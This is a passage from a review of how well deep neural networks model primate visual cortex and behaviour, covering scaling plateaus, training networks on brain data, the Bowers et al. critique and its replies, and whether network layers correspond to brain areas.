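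Other evidence suggests that larger networks still make better brain models. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a large network that learns without labels, and compared them with human fMRI and MEG recordings. Larger versions matched the brain slightly better. The average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as the network grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights. Most of the improvement was in higher regions, including prefrontal areas outside the ventral stream, with little in V1 and V2. Scaling may therefore still improve models of the wider brain after it has stopped improving models of the ventral stream.

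Two studies weaken the link between recognition and brain match by showing that a good match requires little recognition training. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks that learned to sort images into between 2 and 64 broad classes. Some matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 classes. But when the researchers formed the classes by grouping images by their raw pixels, the trained networks matched worse than untrained ones. For V1, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that recognition training improved predictions only modestly over random weights, and that hand-designed filters did better than either.

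The plateau could also come from limits in the tests. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different networks obtained similar scores on human fMRI data, and that the best of them predicted a person's responses as well as another person's brain did. A better model could not score higher on a test like that. Such a limit is unlikely to explain Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau, because their neural scores levelled off at less than half of the possible maximum.

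Kriegeskorte's first forecast, that the same networks would perform demanding tasks and explain both brain activity and behaviour, has come only partly true. Networks now do each of these to some extent, and there are signs that the parts can work together. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports using a model of visual cortex to guide electrical stimulation that changed monkeys' perceptual choices. But the networks that recognise objects best are no longer the ones that explain IT best.

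### Predicting behaviour

The fourth forecast covered reaction times, similarity judgements, mistakes and the course of movements. Researchers have made the most progress on mistakes and similarity. Linsley and colleagues note that networks' patterns of error have come to resemble people's, and that networks can predict which objects people consider similar in meaning. But Qian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neither larger networks nor newer architectures significantly improved the match to human similarity judgements. Other studies they cite found that people and networks still disagreed a good deal about which images were hard.

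Ordinary test photographs may also conceal disagreements between people and networks, because both classify most of them correctly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images that would reveal such disagreements. They tested four networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the kind of network that Gaziv and colleagues had found so effective at shifting human perception. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

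The four networks agreed with individual people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The average had to be near 50 percent, because on every picture one of the two competing networks agreed with the person and the other disagreed. But no network came out ahead, even though their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71 to 80 percent. A more human-like network could have agreed with people on most of its pictures, since the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 85 percent of the time.

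Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to create the pictures, provide a fairer estimate of the gap. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were made to be awkward, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday photographs. But the experiment shows that resisting adversarial examples does not give a network the same category boundaries as humans. Qian and colleagues likewise found that training networks to resist these examples did not bring them closer to monkey V4 and IT, although it improves predictions of V1 and V2.

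Reaction times are harder to model, because a standard feedforward network takes the same number of steps for every image. A recurrent network that runs until its confidence is high enough, like the one van Bergen and Kriegeskorte described, at least produces a time to compare with a person's. Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score measures only which objects an observer confuses, so its steady rise isn't evidence for or against this part of the forecast.

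*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) argues that when researchers can adjust models to fit human responses, the best-fitting model is not necessarily the right one.

### Training on brain and human data

Kriegeskorte's fifth forecast was that new training methods would push networks towards agreement with brain and behavioural measurements. This has happened, with some of the most encouraging results since 2015. Linsley and colleagues' method, "harmonization", uses the ClickMe maps. The network still learns to label ImageNet photographs, but training also penalises it when the pixels that influence its decision differ from the regions people highlighted. Training on this scale is possible because players have annotated about a quarter of the ImageNet images.

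Harmonized networks produced more human-like maps, as they were trained to do. They also predicted IT responses better, although the method used no neural recordings, and their reactions to adversarial examples became more like people's. The decline is therefore not inevitable with deep networks. Linsley and colleagues regard harmonization as a demonstration more than a solution. They hope that training on moving, three-dimensional scenes, closer to what an infant sees, will produce similar strategies without anyone marking the important parts.

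Other researchers have trained networks directly on neural data. Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT more closely. According to Qian and colleagues, this made the networks harder to fool and closer to human behaviour. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that learned only from human fMRI responses, with no recognition task. They rivalled the best task-trained networks at predicting activity in areas selective for faces, bodies, words and places.

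Researchers have more brain data now than in 2015, when Kriegeskorte thought that task training constrained models much more strongly than brain data did. Largely for this reason, it is no longer clear that his view holds for some brain areas. In the fMRI dataset used by Raugel and colleagues, eight people each saw up to 10,000 pictures, about a hundred times as many as in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's study.

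Researchers can also choose new images according to what a model gets wrong or has yet to learn. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a 2026 study in which Cowley and colleagues alternated between recording from macaque V4 and retraining their model. They then used the resulting accurate model to develop much more compact ones, which challenges the assumption that predicting the visual cortex takes millions of weights. The fifth forecast has held up well, though these methods have mostly produced models of particular areas, not of the whole visual system.

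### Beyond naming objects

The eighth forecast was that the field would move on to harder visual functions. Six years later, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) argued in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* that networks still lacked something basic, since a network can label objects without representing them as objects. If a golden ball rolls behind a box, people keep representing it while it is hidden and expect it to come out on the other side. If it comes out a different colour, they may still see it as the same ball. A feedforward network that analyses each video frame separately cannot carry its representation of the ball from one frame to the next.

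According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, models would need to group the features that belong to one object, fill in its hidden parts, and keep track of it as it moves or disappears. Psychologists had studied all of these abilities for decades, and the two researchers proposed turning the psychologists' experiments into shared tests for people and networks.

Engineers have since moved well beyond labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its network performs well both on tasks that need one answer per image and on tasks that need an answer for every part of it, such as dividing a scene into objects. *FOVI* (2026) describes a network that, like the eye, samples an image finely at the centre of its gaze and coarsely elsewhere. A large version reached 84.4 percent accuracy from a single fixation of about 4,000 pixels and 85.3 percent from three, compared with 87.1 percent for the same kind of network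 given the full image of about 50,000 pixels. Three fixations took about as much computation as the full image, so only the single fixation saved computation.

Brain models have improved more slowly, partly because object recognition depends mainly on the ventral stream. The dorsal and lateral streams contribute to seeing motion, guiding action and understanding what others are doing. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) tested a version of the Krizhevsky network against all three streams. By ordinary linear prediction, the network matched the dorsal and lateral streams at least about as well as the ventral stream. On a stricter measure, which also compares the individual components of the responses, it scored 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.058 for the dorsal and 0.047 for the lateral, close to an untrained network. A network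 trained to name objects is probably a poor starting point for modelling the other streams' functions.

Networks trained on more suitable tasks look more promising. *STSBench*, a dataset of dorsal-stream recordings, cites earlier work in which researchers used a network trained to estimate its own motion through a scene, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for the same task. It also notes that few studies of that stream have used natural scenes. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that a video model's predictions of upcoming video matched human visual cortex better than the video already shown, which suggests that prediction may be another useful training task.

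*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* comes closest to linking vision with action. It compared the brain activity of people playing video games with three networks that had learned to play the same games. All three networks predicted activity along the dorsal stream, and one of the more advanced ones predicted it best. Engineering progress may still be improving brain models in this area, as it once did for object recognition, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

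## How the article was received, and whether predicting brain activity explains vision

Vision scientists took up the proposal quickly. In 2016 the organisers of a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *What do deep neural networks tell us about biological vision?*, cited Kriegeskorte's article when describing the excitement over how closely networks resembled primate brains. Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo, who had both worked on the 2014 search through thousands of networks, made a similar case that year. They wanted a model that could predict how every neuron in an area would respond to any image, with identifiable parts for intermediate areas such as V1, V2 and V4. In 2018 Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas extended the programme beyond vision under the name "cognitive computational neuroscience". Kriegeskorte described it to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute as "a whole new field".

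Kriegeskorte wrote in the 2015 article that if researchers could build models that performed complex real-world tasks and also explained the brain activity and behaviour involved, then for those tasks "we will understand how the brain works". Much of the later dispute concerns whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it.

### One black box for another

Kriegeskorte had two answers to the objection that it is pointless to model the brain, a network too complicated to understand, with another such network.

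Kriegeskorte agreed that predicting neural responses is not enough to explain vision. But an artificial network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, show the network as many images as they like, and disable any part to see what changes. He called this "synthetic neurophysiology".

Kriegeskorte also answered that some of the brain's mechanisms may have no concise description. That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that vision is one of those cases. Cowley and colleagues derived compact models of V4 from a larger one, which suggests that at least part of the visual system is simpler than the big networks imply.

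The first answer is stronger, but it holds only if the network and the brain work in similar ways. If the network predicts neural responses in some other way, researchers could understand the network perfectly and still learn little about vision.

### The case against prediction scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) attacked that assumption in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They mention the 2015 article only in passing, to reject its suggestion that adversarial examples resemble visual illusions. Their main target is the claim, common by then, that deep networks are the best models of human vision. Kriegeskorte co-authored two of the papers they quote for this claim.

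Most of the evidence for that claim comes from showing a network and a brain the same varied images and calculating one overall score. Bowers and colleagues object that one cannot tell from such a score which image features produced the match. In the photographs that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used, for example, faces are similar in colour and texture as well as shape. A controlled experiment would change one of these and hold the others constant. Brain-Score includes some images whose makers deliberately varied the size and position of the objects, but it averages the results over all of them.

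A digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two have almost nothing in common inside. Bowers and colleagues describe a study by Dujmović and colleagues showing that a network can likewise score well on a comparison with the brain while classifying objects in a very different way. The researchers added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the object's category, and the network learned to classify the photographs by the patches. When categories that evoked very different responses in monkey IT also had patches far apart, the network's RSA score with IT came close to that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. With other arrangements of the patches, the score fell.

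This result shows that a network can get a high RSA score even if it recognises objects by completely different features from those the brain uses. It does not show that ordinary networks get their scores in this way, because the experimenters had to arrange the patches to suit the IT data. Natural photographs contain confounds too, since an animal's shape and the texture of its coat nearly always occur together.

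Bowers and colleagues also cite evidence that networks predict cortical activity better when their responses vary along more independent dimensions, whatever their architecture or training. More dimensions give researchers more variables to combine into a prediction. This probably explains only part of the advantage, because researchers test their predictions on new images, where irrelevant variables tend to make the predictions worse.

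### What the networks got wrong

Bowers and colleagues list more than a dozen findings from vision psychology that the networks of the time failed to reproduce. The best known is that people identify objects mainly by shape. They recognise line drawings about as quickly as colour photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. People call it a cat, but a standard network labelled it an elephant with 64 percent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

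Different training can make networks rely more on shape, but this may not carry over to new objects. Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks to classify unfamiliar figures that they could tell apart by shape or by another clue, such as the colour of one segment. People used shape, but the networks used the other clue, even when the researchers had first trained them to rely on shape and then frozen 49 of their 50 layers.

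A second failure of the networks involves the relations between an object's parts. In one set of experiments, people learned to identify simple figures made of lines and then saw two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the image but left every line on the same side of its neighbours. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks confused both kinds with the original, even after training on such relations.

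The third example is uncrowding. People looking at two vertical lines, one above the other, can judge whether the upper line is shifted to the left or right. Surrounding the lines with a square makes the task much harder, but adding a row of squares on either side makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines as separate from them. Standard networks do not show this effect. LAMINART, a model designed to group parts of an image, reproduces some of it.

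Networks' mistakes also looked less human when researchers used a stricter measure. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a network each get 80 percent of images right, by chance they would both be right on 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 percent. On photographs reduced to their edges, Bowers and colleagues report a kappa of 0.17 between people and the ten leading Brain-Score models. At that kappa, the person and network in this example would agree on about 73 percent of images, only five points above chance. Networks trained on much larger image collections did better, but a substantial gap remained.

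Bowers and colleagues also question whether training on recognition should lead to brain-like vision. Evolution shaped the visual system under many pressures, and animals use it to move around and handle things as well as to recognize them. Bowers and colleagues cite a simulation in which virtual robots selected only for behaving in novel ways walked further than robots selected for walking, so training directly for an ability may not be the best way to produce it. This is a fair reason for doubt, but the 2014 experiments showed that selecting small networks for recognition made them better models of IT.

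### The replies

The journal published the critique with 29 commentaries. In one of them, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) objected that the critics had no better model to offer. They argued that because vision starts from images, a theory of vision must eventually accept any image as input. A separate model for each laboratory effect would cover almost none of the images that people can see.

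DiCarlo and colleagues also began turning the critics' examples into Brain-Score tests. They found that some networks already predicted the human data from one experiment, on how people use the overall arrangement of a shape, to within the noise ceiling. Two of the other papers had tested networks without collecting human data, so they argued that these papers could not show a difference between networks and people. Three more contained measurements, such as reaction times, that the benchmark had no standard way of predicting.

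The critics have a better model for some tasks but not for others. Erdogan and Jacobs asked people to judge the similarity of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects built from blocks. The best network predicted 64 percent of the judgements, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while a Bayesian model that inferred the object's shape from the image predicted 87 percent. This satisfies Kriegeskorte's own rule for a valid challenge, because a different kind of model predicted behaviour more accurately. But neither this model nor LAMINART explains how people recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

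Kriegeskorte replied in another commentary, written with Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), which described deep networks as "a language for expressing computational hypotheses". They accepted that current networks do not explain many psychological findings, but added that no other model explains all the evidence either. They wanted models that could pass both controlled experiments and tests on large sets of natural images. Controlled experiments answer precise questions but may miss what makes natural vision difficult, and the broader image tests may not reveal why one model does better than another.

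Other researchers pointed to controlled experiments that networks had passed. De Vries and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories much as people do, while a network trained to distinguish types of scene did not. Bowers and colleagues noted in their response to the commentaries that an untrained network also showed the effect to some degree, which weakens the case that learning to recognise objects produces it.

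Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon deep networks. One of the four approaches they had recommended was to keep modifying standard networks until they reproduced the psychological findings. They considered the ability to process photographs a bonus rather than a requirement, because simpler models had already explained effects that the large networks could not. They were building their own set of tests, called MindSet, based on controlled experiments.

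Their most important complaint was that DiCarlo and colleagues had not dealt with confounds. Adding psychology experiments to Brain-Score will not help much if the benchmark still reduces each one to an overall score. In the experiment on the arrangement of shapes, for example, the researchers found that altering the arrangement affected people much more than it affected any of the four networks they tested. To show that newer networks behave like people, Brain-Score would need to report how much the same alteration affects them. The critics are right about this, and the change would be easy to make.

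### Whether the framework can fail

Golan and colleagues argued that a failed network does not refute deep networks in general, just as a wrong calculation does not refute mathematics. A large enough recurrent network can approximate any dynamical system, including the brain. They concluded that researchers could falsify particular hypotheses expressed as networks, but not the whole class of networks.

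This does make the framework unfalsifiable, as they acknowledge. That is acceptable if the framework is a language, but then it isn't a theory of vision. If networks can imitate any mechanism, finding one that matches the brain is no evidence about which mechanism the brain uses. The claim that deep networks are the "current best" models therefore has to be about particular networks, and their failures count against it. Bowers and colleagues replied that nobody had claimed that one failure refuted all networks, and that they were objecting to exaggerated claims about existing ones.

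The positions are closer than they seem, because LAMINART and several of the critics' other preferred models are also neural networks. The two sides disagree about which networks to build and how to test them.

Golan and colleagues proposed judging the research programme as a whole. They drew on Doerig and colleagues (2023), who named it "neuroconnectionism", and on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos argued that every theory faces contrary evidence from the start, so a few failures are not reason enough to abandon it. He called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain away old failures.

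By that standard, the record is mixed but fairly good. Linsley and colleagues' harmonized networks became better at predicting IT without any training on neural data, which is the kind of unexpected success Lakatos had in mind. But researchers also predicted that better recognition would keep producing better models of IT, and that prediction failed. If they respond to each failure by switching to another network and reporting its best score, the programme will degenerate.

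### What a match can show

Kriegeskorte's own group produced some of the best evidence that match scores have limits. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared a range of architectures with human IT, with and without training on object recognition and with and without fitting to the brain data. The researchers tested each combination on images they had not used for fitting. Networks with quite different designs all did well once they were both trained and fitted.

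The features these networks share, such as many layers of simple local filters, may be what matters for modelling IT, which would support Kriegeskorte's general case for deep networks. Alternatively, the test may be unable to distinguish good models from bad ones. Both explanations may be partly right, but in either case a high score is a poor reason to prefer one of these networks to another.

A simple example shows how fitting can hide differences. Suppose network A has one unit that responds to shape, with strength a₁, and one that responds to texture, with strength a₂. In network B, the first unit responds to both, so b₁ = a₁ + a₂, and the second responds only to texture, so b₂ = a₂. A neuron whose response is 3a₁ + a₂ is then equally easy to predict from either network:

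3a₁ + a₂ = 3b₁ − 2b₂

Both networks get a perfect score after fitting, although only A has a unit for shape alone. RSA without fitting could distinguish them, because mixing shape and texture changes how far apart the responses to different images are. The units of one real network are not exact mixtures of another's, so fitting usually reduces the differences between networks without removing them.

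The same problem affects predictions of behaviour, as *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* warned. More data of the same kind may not solve it, because the best networks in *Only Brains Align with Brains* had already reached the limit of the test.

A low prediction score, even after generous fitting, is good evidence that a network lacks something the brain has. A high score shows that researchers can reconstruct the neural responses from information in the network, at least for images like those tested. To find out whether the network uses that information as the brain does, researchers need experiments that change one feature at a time, or images on which rival models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such images in 2020 as "controversial stimuli", and Reznik and colleagues later took the same approach.

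### Whether layers correspond to brain areas

Kriegeskorte's third prediction was that each layer should correspond to an area of the visual hierarchy, both in its responses and in which images it represents as similar. The 2014 results were encouraging because the lower layers of the Krizhevsky network generally resembled early visual cortex and the higher layers resembled inferior temporal cortex (IT).

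But a general trend is much weaker than a one-to-one correspondence between layers and brain areas. The Krizhevsky network has eight layers and many later networks have dozens, while the ventral stream has four main areas. Researchers usually try several layers and assign each brain area the one that predicts it best. In 2014, the Krizhevsky network reached the noise ceiling for IT only when the researchers combined several layers with added classifiers, so no single layer corresponded to IT.

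Even the trend has not appeared in every study. Bowers and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared many networks with new fMRI recordings. For familiar objects, early layers matched V1 well, but later layers did not closely match higher areas. For unfamiliar objects, no layer closely matched any area. The networks included CORnet-S, which other researchers had called the best current model of the ventral stream.

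Scores for a single area can be inconsistent too. When Bowers and colleagues wrote their critique, Brain-Score had two tests of V1, and networks' scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.42. One version of MobileNet ranked in the top ten on the first test, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the second, with 0.245. If two sets of V1 recordings give such different rankings, neither can establish that a particular layer of a network corresponds to V1.

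Timing is also a problem, because the categories in Kietzmann and colleagues' recordings emerged in a different order from the one a single pass through a network's layers would produce. A layer might match an area's first response but not its later ones, and the match would then last only a fraction of a second.

The third forecast has therefore come true only loosely. Early layers often resemble early visual areas, and later layers later ones, but nobody has built a network whose layers reliably correspond one-to-one to the areas of the ventral stream.
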